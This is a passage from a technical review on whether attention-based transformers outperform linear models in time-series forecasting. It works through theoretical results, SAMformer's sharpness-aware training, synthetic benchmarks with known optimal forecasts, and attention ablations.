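where V measures the error due to noise and Q the error due to drift. If Q is eight times larger, the best history is half as long. A longer record can then make a linear forecaster worse unless it discounts the oldest data, and a model with few weights has an advantage because it can learn from a short recent stretch.

Linear models also misrepresent covariates (outside influences) whose effects are not proportional. Electricity demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of cooling, but a linear weight on temperature can only push the forecast in one direction as temperature rises. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts that depend on covariates. Tuning, with the best variants picked on the test set, raised the scores of its regression baselines by 7 to 9 points, but they still trailed most of the newer models. Linearity can't fully explain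 this, because one of the trailing baselines was XGBoost, which combines decision trees and can represent curved effects.

*EffiCANet* (2024) claims more broadly that linear models deteriorate significantly on datasets with many variables because they miss non-linear dependencies. The benchmarks only partly support this. On Electricity, which has 321 channels, the full matrix scored 0.133 at H = 96 and PatchTST scored 0.129 to 0.130. On Traffic, which has 862, PatchTST led by about 5% to 6%. PatchTST also treats channels separately, so its lead on Traffic cannot come from relationships between sensors. It more likely comes from non-linear structure within each sensor's own history, which 862 sensors may provide enough data to learn.

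## What the theorems on attention prove

PatchTST's lead on Traffic shows that a model with attention can forecast well. But since late 2024, several theoretical papers have argued that attention itself puts a forecasting model at a disadvantage.

Whether such an argument applies to small datasets depends on the kind of error it concerns. Part of any model's error is unpredictable noise. Representation error is the extra error that would remain even if the weights were chosen with full knowledge of how the data are generated. Estimation error is added because the weights are fitted to a finite sample; for least squares it is the σ²p / (n − p − 1) from the previous section. Training can also stop before it reaches the best fit to the sample. Having less data increases estimation error but doesn't change representation error.

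### Attention without softmax on linear data

The most detailed proof is by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* Its first author, Yufa Zhou, is not the Zhou of Informer or of FEDformer. The data follow an autoregression of order p, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus a random shock of variance σ²:

xₜ₊₁ = ρ₁xₜ + ρ₂xₜ₋₁ + … + ρₚxₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁

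The series fluctuates around zero without drifting away. Since the shock is unpredictable, the best forecast is the weighted sum, and its error is σ².

The model receives the L values of the look-back window (n in the paper's notation) as a matrix of overlapping stretches, each p + 1 values long. For p = 1 and L = 4, the matrix is

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | 0 |

Each complete column is a worked example, with p past values at the top and the value that followed them at the bottom. The last column holds the latest p values, with a zero in place of the forecast.

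The columns are the tokens. The layer scores each complete column against the last one, using a learned matrix, and adds up the columns in proportion to their scores. Because it omits softmax, the scores can be negative and need not sum to one. Multiplying everything out gives the forecast

x̂ = bᵀGAx

where x holds the latest p values, b and A contain learned weights, and G is a table of averages. The entry in row j and column k of G is the product of the jth and kth values in a column, averaged over the complete columns. Every term in the forecast therefore multiplies three observed values, two inside G and one from x. Zhou and colleagues call these terms cubic features.

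### The order-1 case

With p = 1, the best forecast is ρ times the latest value, x_L. The paper works through a restricted version of the layer that has a single adjustable number, α:

x̂ = αSx_L, where S = (1/L) Σ xᵢxᵢ₊₁

Over a long window, S approaches ρv, where v is the variance of the series, so α = 1/v gives the ideal forecast. Over a short window, S fluctuates, so the layer multiplies x_L by a noisy estimate of ρ even though the true ρ is constant. For ρ = 0.5, the paper's formulas give an excess error of about 10% of σ² with a window of 20 values, 3% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000.

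Zhou and colleagues present this case as a warm-up, and the layer can do better with other weights. It can compute the average of (xᵢ₊₁ − ρxᵢ)², which estimates σ², and multiply ρx_L by the ratio of that estimate to σ². The ratio is close to 1, and a short calculation gives an excess error of about 2ρ²v/L, or 0.7% of σ² at L = 100 for the same ρ. Although these weights contain the exact value of ρ, the forecast is still imperfect because the layer can't multiply x_L by a constant. Every coefficient it applies is an average over the window, which fluctuates.

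### The general result

For higher orders, the proof treats each entry of G, multiplied by each of the latest p values, as a separate input to a linear regression. This regression is at least as flexible as the attention layer, whose coefficients must all come from the same b and A. Even so, it cannot reproduce the latest p values exactly. If Δ is the covariance matrix of the part it misses, and ρ now stands for the whole list of p weights, then

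best attention error ≥ σ² + ρᵀΔρ

The last term is positive for every finite window. When the shocks follow a normal distribution, Δ is approximately B/L for a matrix B that depends only on the process, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The gap disappears in the limit of an infinitely long window, and the paper gives weights with which attention matches the linear forecast in that limit.

The result extends to many other linear processes, provided the shocks are independent and symmetric and have finite moments up to the sixth. The benchmark for these processes is the best linear forecast from the latest p values. Zhou and colleagues caution that this is no longer the best possible forecast when older values also contain useful information, as they do in a moving-average process.

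The theorems also cover several attention layers in sequence. Adding a layer usually lowers the best achievable error and never raises it, since the new layer can leave its input unchanged. For more than one layer, the theorems prove only that attention cannot beat the linear forecast, not that it always does worse.

### Forecasts fed back into the model

To forecast further ahead, Zhou and colleagues use the step-by-step method, for which they borrow the term "chain of thought" from language models. For order 1, the best forecast h steps ahead is again ρʰx_L, which shrinks to the mean of zero. Its error is

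MSE(h) = v(1 − ρ²ʰ)

With ρ = 0.9, the error reaches 65% of the variance of the series after five steps and 88% after ten.

The formula describes the optimal linear forecast, although the paper treats this collapse to the mean as a weakness of attention in forecasting. The past becomes less informative about the more distant future, so a forecast that stayed far from the mean would be worse. Direct multi-step forecasting would not help, because the best direct forecast is also ρʰx_L. The error approaches v at an exponential rate and then levels off, so the paper's statement that errors compound exponentially is easy to misread as a claim that they grow without limit.

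The proof of collapse covers only linear rules applied repeatedly, so it does not apply to attention, whose forecast is cubic. Zhou and colleagues instead prove that attention's error is at least as large as the linear forecast's at every horizon. Attention's error therefore passes any given threshold at the same horizon as the linear forecast's or an earlier one.

### The accompanying experiments

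The experiments used artificial autoregressive series of 50,000 values, with 70% for training. The baseline was a least-squares fit with the correct order p. On a process of order 5, a one-layer attention model had a window of eight values, which gave it only three complete columns. It followed the series but had a higher one-step error than least squares. When the models forecast 50 steps by feeding their predictions back in, both collapsed to the mean, and attention's forecasts became inaccurate sooner.

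The researchers then varied the window from p + 5 to p + 200 values for processes of order p = 3, 5 and 7, with seven random seeds. Attention improved as the window grew but remained less accurate than least squares. With a window of 100 values, increasing the number of layers from one to five reduced the error by smaller and smaller amounts, until it levelled off at about the least-squares error.

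These results fit the theory, though some of a trained model's error may also come from training failing to find the best weights. Data was not scarce here, since 35,000 training values are ample for a linear model with five weights, whose estimation error would be about 0.01% of σ².

### Why the gap does not explain overfitting

No model can beat the linear forecast on this kind of data, because the linear forecast is already the best one possible. The theorem's more informative result is that attention does strictly worse. Both models have weights chosen with full knowledge of the process, so neither can overfit. The gap therefore comes only from representation error and does not depend on the amount of training data.

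The theoretical gap closes as the look-back window grows, so a longer window should help transformers, but it did not help those that Zeng and colleagues tested. The gap is also too small to match their results. Even with ρ = 0.9, the better order-1 setting has a one-step excess error of about 2.5% of σ² at L = 336, while FEDformer's errors on Electricity and Exchange-Rate were well over a third higher than those of the best linear models.

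The comparison also doesn't measure attention's ability to adapt to different series. Although the title refers to in-context forecasting, in which a model infers the rule from the window, the theorem optimises both models for a single process whose rule never changes. If half the series had ρ = 0.9 and half had ρ = −0.9, a single linear weight would fail, as in the earlier example of two regimes. αSx_L would adapt, because S is usually positive for the first kind of series and negative for the second. The cubic features therefore help on such a mixture, although they reduce accuracy on one linear process.

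Zhou and colleagues reject the interpretation that transformers cannot fit time series. They conclude that transformers do not substantially outperform linear models, which the theorems support for linear data but not for data in general.

### Adding back the missing parts

A real transformer has components that this model lacks, including feed-forward layers, which remove the gap completely. The last column already contains the latest p values, so a feed-forward layer could compute their weighted sum and write it in the empty slot without attention. The paper leaves feed-forward layers to future work, although it notes evidence that they contribute much of transformers' accuracy on time series.

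PatchTST can also avoid the problem because, like most transformers, it adds each layer's output to its input, which lets information bypass attention. Even if the attention and feed-forward layers contributed nothing, the patches would still reach the final matrix, which has separate weights for each position. PatchTST can therefore represent a linear forecaster, apart from the effects of its normalisation steps. If it does worse than a linear forecaster on a small dataset, the cause must be estimation or training.

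The gap also depends on how the data enter the model. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) shows that a single layer of attention without softmax can represent an autoregression exactly if each token includes a code for its position. The scores can then depend on positions alone, so that a value three steps back always gets the same weight, whatever its size. Zhou and colleagues left out such codes because their matrix already fixes the order of the values within each column. Without the codes, their scores depend only on the observed values, which is why the coefficients fluctuate.

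In a small experiment in the same paper, one layer of attention did slightly better with softmax than without it, but still no better than least squares. Softmax also restricts what a head can compute. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and Liu, 2025) analyses this restriction for a single attention head with no other components. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the head can only average past values and rescale the result. It cannot give some lags positive weights and others negative ones. Continuing a straight line requires mixed signs, with a weight of 2 on the latest value and −1 on the one before it. When the true rule has mixed signs, the head smooths the series too much. Two heads could represent the straight-line rule, one contributing the positive term and the other the negative, so the restriction matters less in a full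 transformer, which normally has several heads.

Other theorems are more favourable to deeper or more complete models. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* proves that some transformers can fit an autoregression to the series in their input by carrying out gradient descent in their layers. *In-context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, by Cole, Zhao and colleagues, studies a family of noisy linear systems rather than one. It proves that transformers whose depth grows logarithmically can achieve errors comparable to those of least squares. It also derives a lower bound, which does not shrink to zero, on the error of shallow models. These are again results about representation. They show that good weights exist, but not whether training on a short record would find them.

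### An argument about training

Ke, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Attention*, blame the way attention learns. They analyse a simplified softmax model with m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ⟨softmax(x_L wᵣ x), x⟩

Here x is the window, x_L its latest value, and the angle brackets denote a weighted sum of the window's values. A unit gives more weight to values with the same sign as x_L if its wᵣ is positive, and to values with the opposite sign if its wᵣ is negative. Each aᵣ is fixed at a random choice of +1 or −1, so training adjusts only the wᵣ.

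In Ke and colleagues' artificial data, the next value correlates positively with the latest value but not with earlier ones. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose individual weights hardly move during training. They conclude that each wᵣ ends up with the same sign as its aᵣ, and they call this asymmetric learning. Units with aᵣ = −1 then give little weight to the latest value, which is the most useful one.

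Both kinds of unit now push the forecast towards the sign of x_L. The positive units average values of that sign, and the negative units average values of the opposite sign and reverse the result. This is sensible because successive values in the training data usually have the same sign. But the test includes only cases where the next value has the opposite sign to x_L. The paper claims that attention cannot reduce its error to the noise level on these cases, however wide the network or large the dataset, and that an NLinear-type linear model can.

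This is a test of what happens when the data change between training and testing, so it would not explain a disadvantage on small datasets even if the proof were sound. The proof also has serious problems:

- The kernel analysis requires every wᵣ to stay very close to its random starting value. About half of them start with the opposite sign to their aᵣ, and those would have to move a long way to change sign.
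- The argument about signs assumes that the model's outputs stay close to zero throughout training. The same theorem states that the training error becomes arbitrarily small, which requires the outputs to match the targets.
- The proof that attention fails takes only a few lines. It considers fixed weighted sums of all the values except the latest, although the units with aᵣ = +1 do use the latest value.
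- The claim about the linear model is too strong. NLinear's weights must sum to one, which leaves it one free weight short of an exact solution in general. A plain linear model would have enough.

Ke and colleagues suggest several remedies, including patches, position encodings that favour recent values and stronger regularisation, but report no experiments on them. PatchTST's results are consistent with patches helping, but its gains have simpler explanations, such as channel independence.

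### Squared error when the future is nearly unpredictable

A third argument concerns the training objective. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) starts from the standard result that expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the conditional mean, the average of all possible futures given the observed past. For electricity demand, this average still has a daily cycle. For an exchange rate, it is almost flat because rises and falls are about equally likely. If the expected future price always equals the current price, the best forecast repeats the last value at every horizon, and the best forecast of returns (the changes in price) is zero.

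An accurate transformer should therefore produce a forecast that looks uninformative on such data, and a better architecture would not change that. This part of the argument is correct, but it implies that transformers and linear models should perform equally well. To explain why transformers do worse, Andreoletti compares two extreme methods. One is a linear model that multiplies the last value by a single weight estimated from the data. The other finds the training window most similar to the current one and copies what happened next.

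The copied future contains its own noise, which has nothing to do with the noise in the future being forecast. If the noise has variance σ² at each of the H steps, then

copying: error ≥ 2Hσ²

one weight: error ≈ Hσ² + (a term that shrinks like 1/n)

where n is the number of training windows. Copying at least doubles the unavoidable error, and more data do not help. The excess is estimation error, so this argument is closer to the problem of small datasets than the other two.

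The argument is weak where it moves from copying to transformers, because a large enough network could imitate the copying method but won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Andreoletti also argues that transformers converge to the flat forecast as data accumulate, assuming that training error eventually becomes a reliable guide to test error for every model in the class. A class that includes copying violates this assumption, because copying has zero training error at any sample size. The convergence argument and the error-doubling result therefore apply to different classes of model.

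The paper tests the argument on the euro–dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds. PatchTST and the one-weight model each forecast the next 30 values from the previous 451. There was one window per trading day, with 811 windows for training and about 233 for testing. PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times the linear model's, and it did worse on 92% of the test windows. The text also gives these results as "nearly three times" and 94%, which contradicts the paper's own figures. PatchTST had evidently not collapsed to the flat forecast, or the two models would have tied. In preliminary experiments, larger versions of PatchTST did even worse.

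Of the nine long-term forecasting benchmarks, only Exchange-Rate clearly resembles this case. There too, the transformers of 2022 did worse than repeating the last value. The argument is much weaker for Electricity or Traffic, where the conditional mean has a strong cycle that a model can learn.

The euro–dollar test does not show that attention caused the transformer's worse result, because the linear model had only one weight to estimate and its form already included the right answer. A full linear forecaster would have 451 weights for each future step. With 811 training windows, the least-squares formula gives an excess error of 451/359, or about 1.26, times the unavoidable error σ², for a total of about 2.3σ². Without a penalty on its weights, that model would probably have done worse than PatchTST.

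## Experiments on synthetic data with a known best forecast

On a real dataset, nobody knows how much of a model's error was avoidable. NLinear's MSE of 0.374 on ETTh1 could be close to the lowest possible score or far above it. Researchers who generate their own data know the rule behind it, so they can calculate the best possible forecast and measure how far each model falls short. Under squared error, the expected error splits exactly into two parts:

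expected error = variance of the unpredictable noise + (forecast − best forecast)²

A model's mean squared error is the variance of the noise plus an avoidable error, and only the avoidable error depends on the model. If the noise has a variance of 1 and two models score 1.02 and 1.10, their avoidable errors are 0.02 and 0.10. The second is five times the first, although the raw scores differ by only 8%. However, a result on synthetic data may hold only for the kind of series the researchers chose to generate.

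### Clean cycles and textbook processes

In *SynTSBench*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 15 models on many kinds of artificial series, with a 96-step window. On a noise-free sum of ten sine waves, DLinear's MSE was 0.0000000002, against 0.0005 for iTransformer, 0.008 for PatchTST and 0.77 for Autoformer. The theory of characteristic roots predicts this, because a sum of sine waves obeys a linear recurrence. Exponential growth does too, and DLinear again had almost no error, while PatchTST's MSE was 0.054. A logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, doesn't obey a linear recurrence, and PatchTST did better on it, with an MSE of 0.000003 against 0.004 for DLinear.

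DLinear had no such advantage on a noisy periodic signal. When the noise was as strong as the signal, the squared distance between DLinear's forecast and the clean signal was 0.035 at H = 96, compared with 0.029 for iTransformer and 0.047 for PatchTST.

The table shows MSE on random processes at a horizon of 10 steps. The reference method is ARIMA for the first three processes, repeating the last value for the random walk, and forecasting the mean for white noise.

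| Process | Reference | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | Autoformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1) | 6.09 | 6.47 | 7.60 | 8.24 | 8.68 |
| ARMA(2,2) | 4.20 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| Dependence on values 50 steps back | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 2.01 |
| Random walk | 5.38 | 11.24 | 6.60 | 8.00 | 25.95 |
| White noise | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

ARMA processes are autoregressions whose shocks also carry over into later steps. On ARMA(2,2), all three transformers did slightly worse than always forecasting the mean, which scores 4.80. DLinear did badly on the random walk, probably because it has to learn from the data that its weights should sum to one, whereas PatchTST's instance normalisation builds this in.

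### A linear task that defeats a small transformer

Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, designed an experiment to find out why a transformer falls short. They generated data from the rule

Y = XW* + ε

where X holds 512 past values for each of seven channels, Y holds 96 future values for each, W* is a fixed random matrix and ε is noise. All the entries are random draws from a normal distribution. There were 10,000 examples for training and 5,000 for validation.

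This experiment has plenty of data, at least for a linear model. The seven channels follow the same rule independently, so they supply 70,000 independent examples for estimating 512 weights per future step. The linear model's excess error is about 0.7% of the noise variance, according to the least-squares formula.

The transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward part:

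f(X) = [X + A(X) X W_V W_O] W

Here A(X) is a 7 × 7 matrix of attention weights. Attention runs across channels, so, as with iTransformer, the objection that attention loses the order of time steps does not apply. The model can also represent the right answer exactly, because only XW remains if W_V or W_O is zero.

Nevertheless, ordinary training with Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, produced a validation error well above that of least squares. Ilbert and colleagues then froze the attention weights at their random starting values and trained only W, which reduced the error but did not remove the gap. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the frozen layer adds a mixture of other channels to each input, and no choice of W can fully cancel it. Other learning rates and optimisers did not solve the problem.

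Ilbert's group blames the training of attention rather than the number of parameters, arguing that the attention weights add only 2% to the total. That figure is doubtful, because with the dimensions given in the paper, the four attention matrices hold 32,768 weights and W holds 49,152, so attention adds 67%. The paper's table of model sizes is consistent with the 2%, so its description of the model contradicts its parameter count. A better argument for blaming training is that the same network succeeded on the same data with a different training method.

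### Sharpness-aware minimisation

That method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low training loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

minimise over w: max L(w + e), for all e no longer than ρ

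Suppose two solutions both have zero loss, but the loss at a distance d is 50d² around one and 0.5d² around the other. The ordinary training objective is equal at both. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the solution. With ρ = 0.1, that loss is 0.5 for the sharp solution and 0.005 for the flat one.

Finding the true maximum would be too slow, so each training step approximates it:

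1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at that point and use it to update the original weights w.

Each step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary training.

When trained with SAM, the transformer reached the least-squares solution on the linear task, so neither its architecture nor the amount of data prevented a good forecast. Ilbert and colleagues describe the transformer trained without SAM as severely overfitted, so SAM's success does not mean that ordinary training failed to fit the training data. Overfitting is a form of estimation error, and SAM, like a ridge penalty, favours some solutions over others that may fit the training data equally well. On this task, a failure of training and a model too flexible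 for its data may therefore be the same problem.

### Sharp minima and collapsed attention

Ilbert's group measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. It was about 10,000 times higher after ordinary training than after SAM, and freezing the attention weights also lowered it by orders of magnitude. A weakness of this measure is that two models with identical forecasts can differ in sharpness. For example, multiplying W_V by ten and dividing W_O by ten changes the curvature but leaves every forecast unchanged.

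The researchers also tracked the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ a ln a for each row of A. With seven channels, it ranges from 0, when a channel attends to only one channel, to ln 7 ≈ 1.95, when it attends equally to all seven. In the ordinary transformer, A was close to the identity matrix after one pass through the data and barely changed afterwards, so each channel attended almost entirely to itself and the entropy was near 0. Earlier research on language and vision models had linked this "entropy collapse" to unstable training.

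The SAM-trained model made optimal forecasts even though its attention had nearly the same low entropy, so low entropy was not the problem here. σReparam, a competing remedy that rescales every weight matrix to keep attention spread out, raised the entropy to its maximum but improved the forecasts only slightly. It made the rows of A almost equal, so every channel received nearly the same average of all the channels. On this task attention should be concentrated, because no channel helps to forecast another.

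If the attention matrix A were exactly the identity, the model would reduce to the linear forecaster X(I + W_V W_O)W, which could hardly overfit 70,000 examples. The transformer's excess error must therefore come from inputs on which attention differs from the identity, or from training that stopped before reaching the best linear fit. The sharpness and entropy measurements do not distinguish between these two causes.

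### SAMformer on the benchmarks

SAMformer adds instance normalisation to the same small transformer and trains it with SAM. Ilbert and colleagues tested it on eight of the nine long-term forecasting benchmarks, with a 512-step window, five random seeds and the usual four horizons. Its error was on average 16.96% lower than when the same transformer was trained normally. Averaged over horizons, the reduction was 28% on Exchange-Rate, 26% on ETTh1 and 16% on ETTh2, but only 7% on Traffic and 6% on Weather. The three largest reductions were on the three datasets with the fewest training steps, as one would expect if SAM mainly prevents overfitting.

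The results also varied much less between seeds with SAM. On ETTh1, the standard deviation was 0.016 to 0.043 with ordinary training and 0.001 to 0.003 with SAM. On Traffic at H = 336, it fell from 0.154 to 0.001.

SAM also reduced the error of TSMixer, a feed-forward network without attention, by 9.58% on average, so its benefits are not specific to attention. On Traffic at H = 192, TSMixer's error was 0.637 with a standard deviation of 0.444 under ordinary training, and 0.433 with a standard deviation of 0.009 under SAM. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers may have chosen ρ using test error. They used a different ρ for each dataset and horizon, describe it as the value that performed best on the benchmarks, and plot its effect on test error.

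The main results table in *SAMformer* has no linear baseline. The table below adds Zeng and colleagues' scores for NLinear and for repeating the last value, and PatchTST's published scores with a 512-step window. All scores are MSEs at H = 96.

| Dataset | Same transformer, normal training (L = 512) | SAMformer (L = 512) | PatchTST (L = 512) | NLinear (L = 336) | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
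| ETTh1 | 0.509 | 0.381 | 0.370 | 0.374 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.396 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.432 |
| ETTm1 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.293 | 0.306 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.266 |
| Electricity | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.141 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.420 | 0.407 | 0.360 | 0.410 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.259 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.292 | 0.161 | – | 0.089 | 0.081 |

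NLinear beats SAMformer on every dataset except Traffic, despite using a shorter window. PatchTST has scores for seven datasets and beats SAMformer on all of them. Ilbert's table shows the opposite, with PatchTST at 0.414 on ETTh1, because the researchers copied that score from the iTransformer paper, which used a 96-step window. SAMformer does better over long horizons on ETTh1, where its error at 720 hours is 0.427, slightly below the 0.434 of the full matrix that Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted in closed form.

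On Exchange-Rate, SAMformer's error is twice that of repeating the last value at 96 days and also higher at the other three horizons (for example, 1.003 against 0.823 at 720 days). The comparison may be inexact, because Ilbert and colleagues report testing on the last 10% of the data instead of the usual 20%. Even so, a flatter minimum did not keep the model's forecasts close to the latest rate.

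One experiment in the paper includes a linear model, although Ilbert's group does not present it as one. To check that attention was useful, they fixed A at the identity, which makes the network linear apart from its normalisation. SAMformer's average error was 11.93% lower than this variant's. However, the variant's error on ETTh1 at H = 192 was 0.467, with a standard deviation of 0.074, while Zeng's plain Linear model had an error of 0.438 with only 96 hours of history. A linear forecaster that does so badly and varies so much between seeds has not been trained well, so the 11.93% is weak evidence that learned attention helps. The variation between seeds also shows that this set-up can be unstable even without learned attention.

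### Weak signals in ten years of daily data

The linear task in *SAMformer* had plenty of data and, if its entries were standard normal, very little noise. In *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, Garcia and Remy (2026) studied small, noisy datasets instead. They generated ten series with 20 features each, using 2,500 steps for training, or about ten years of trading days, and another 1,500 for testing. Each forecast could use the last ten steps of every feature of every series, which makes 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 inputs.

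The correlation ρ between the target and its best possible forecast ranged from 0.02 to 0.5 (this ρ is unrelated to the one in SAM), so the best forecast explained between 0.04% and 25% of the variance. Each model's score is the correlation between its forecast and the best possible one, so a perfect model scores 1 however noisy the data are.

The transformer alternated attention over time with attention across series, in four blocks. The other models were boosting (a sum of many small decision trees), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The table gives the scores at ρ = 0.1.

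| What determines the target | Lasso | Boosting | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The series' own current features | 0.785 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.212 |
| Its own features one step back | 0.812 | 0.227 | 0.093 | 0.181 |
| Current features of other series | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.118 |
| One feature times the sign of another | 0.001 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.124 |
| Features of other series one step back | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.089 | 0.001 |

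The lasso was far ahead in the first two rows, where its assumption that most weights are zero is correct. It struggled when each series depended on different neighbours, because it uses one set of weights for all ten series. In the fourth row, the positive and negative cases cancel, so no linear model can learn anything, and only the transformer found the pattern. But the transformer failed when the useful inputs came from another series and an earlier step, scoring 0.029 even at ρ = 0.5, compared with 0.460 for the lasso. Garcia and Remy do not explain this failure. When the target combined all five effects, the lasso was the most accurate overall, scoring 0.605 against the transformer's 0.225 at ρ = 0.2.

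Garcia and Remy did not fit ordinary least squares but calculated its expected score for a linear target:

score = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) γ / (1 − γ))

where γ is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 2,000 weights and 2,500 examples, γ is 0.8 and the score at ρ = 0.1 is only 0.05. The transformer scored 0.212 on the same linear task, so being linear is not enough to win when data are this scarce. The comparison is harsh on least squares, however, because it fits each series separately. If it shared weights across the ten series, as the lasso does, the same formula would give about 0.32.

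Garcia and Remy also measured how much having to learn where to attend lowers a transformer's score. They used a smaller transformer, with one layer over time and one across series, on targets that depended only on the previous step. At ρ = 0.03 it scored 0.071, but it scored 0.200 when they fixed its attention over time on the correct step. At ρ = 0.1, fixing the attention made almost no difference (0.455 without it, 0.469 with it). Having to learn the attention pattern therefore lowered the score substantially only when the signal was very weak for the amount of data. The smaller model also did much better than the four-block one, which had scored 0.181 on this kind of target at ρ = 0.1.

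### Stress tests on 24 forecasters

*Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (Lin, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test with a known best forecast. It compares 15 trained models, five pretrained models and four simple statistical methods. Each artificial series had 4,096 steps, and the trained models were fitted on the first 70% (2,867 steps). The window was 512 steps, and the horizons ranged from 1 to 192 steps. The test used ten random versions of each series to judge how stable the results were.

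Lin's group generated the series in pairs that differed in one property:

- a flat or rising average, with noise of standard deviation 0.2
- noise with a normal distribution or with more extreme values
- noise whose strength, averaging 0.4, changed for shorter or longer periods
- two levels between which the series switched, with a 97% or 75% chance of staying put at each step
- occasional outliers that did or did not make the following steps noisier

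The table shows the average squared distance between the models' forecasts and the best forecast. The best forecast's own error averaged 0.256. In a few cases the best forecast used information hidden from the models, so part of the distance was unavoidable.

| Model | Kind | Distance from the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | Recurrent network | 0.006 |
| AR | Linear, 12 past values plus a trend | 0.016 |
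| Non-stationary Transformer | Transformer | 0.021 |
| Autoformer | Transformer | 0.034 |
| DLinear | Linear, 512 past values | 0.077 |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 0.077 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.109 |
| Last value | No training | 0.219 |
| TSMixer | Feed-forward network | 0.304 |

Linear models and transformers do not form separate groups here. The two linear models' distances from the best forecast differ by a factor of five, and the main difference between the models is the number of weights. AR fits 14 numbers and DLinear at least 512 for each future step. At H = 96 there are 2,260 training windows, so the least-squares formula gives an excess error of 512 / 1,747, or 29% of the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.256, that is 0.075, almost exactly DLinear's distance from the best forecast. The close match is partly luck, since DLinear does not use exact least squares and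 the noise is not always independent, but estimation error alone is large enough to explain DLinear's result.

Autoformer's ranking also depends on the data. It was among the worst models on Tan's clean cycles, but most of Lin's series are noise around a simple average, so a smooth, nearly flat forecast can do well. All the trained models used fixed settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

The failures differed by type of series. A rising trend increased TSMixer's distance by 0.305, probably because the test values were higher than any in its training data. The trend did not change AR's distance, since AR fits a trend explicitly, and it barely changed PatchTST's. Frequent switching hurt the last-value forecast most, adding 0.258, because the latest level was soon out of date. Outliers also hurt that forecast, because the last value was sometimes an outlier.

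A higher error did not always mean a worse forecast. Under frequent switching, 14 of the 24 methods had a higher MSE but were closer to the best forecast. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they strengthened the links in a four-channel system after training. The errors of six models rose, but 96% to 99% of the increase was unavoidable noise. PatchTST had the largest avoidable share of the increase, at 3.2% to 3.9%, compared with 1.7% to 1.9% for DLinear and 1.1% to 1.5% for iTransformer.

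Lin's group then tested whether five patterns from the first ten versions of the series held up in three new batches of ten. Only one did so in every batch, which was that frequent switching brought a group of four methods closer to the best forecast at long horizons. TSMixer's trend error had seemed to grow with the horizon, but that pattern did not hold up in every batch, though it had looked convincing at first. Each real benchmark has only one version of its history, so nobody can check a pattern found there this way.

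## Removing attention and examining trained transformers

Researchers have used two methods to test whether transformers need attention to forecast real data well. In an ablation, they delete or replace one component, usually retrain the model, and compare its errors with the original's. In interpretability research, they study the numbers a trained model computes internally, and sometimes change those numbers to see how the forecast responds. The methods test different things, because a trained model may rely on attention even if a version retrained without it would do just as well.

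If removing attention doesn't reduce accuracy, attention may be useless for forecasting in general, or the datasets may lack patterns that attention would help predict. Zeng's reduction of Informer to a linear layer and the frozen-attention results in SAMformer ruled out neither explanation.

### Self-attention in PatchTST

Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, replaced PatchTST's self-attention with a linear layer and tested the altered model on ETTm1. Its errors at the four horizons were 0.290, 0.328, 0.359 and 0.414, compared with 0.290, 0.332, 0.366 and 0.416 for the original. The biggest improvement is 2%, and removing attention may not be the cause, because the original used overlapping 16-step patches and the altered model used non-overlapping 24-step ones. Still, PatchTST is evidently no less accurate without self-attention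 on this dataset.

The same group's model, CATS, keeps only cross-attention, in which the queries come from a different source than the keys and values. CATS learns one query for each future patch and compares it with the patches in the window. Replacing two of its three cross-attention layers with self-attention raised the error at H = 720 from 0.194 to 0.210 on Electricity and from 0.400 to 0.442 on ETTm1. But cross-attention weights also depend on the content of the window, so the result is evidence against self-attention but not against attention in general.

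### Replacing attention with fixed weights

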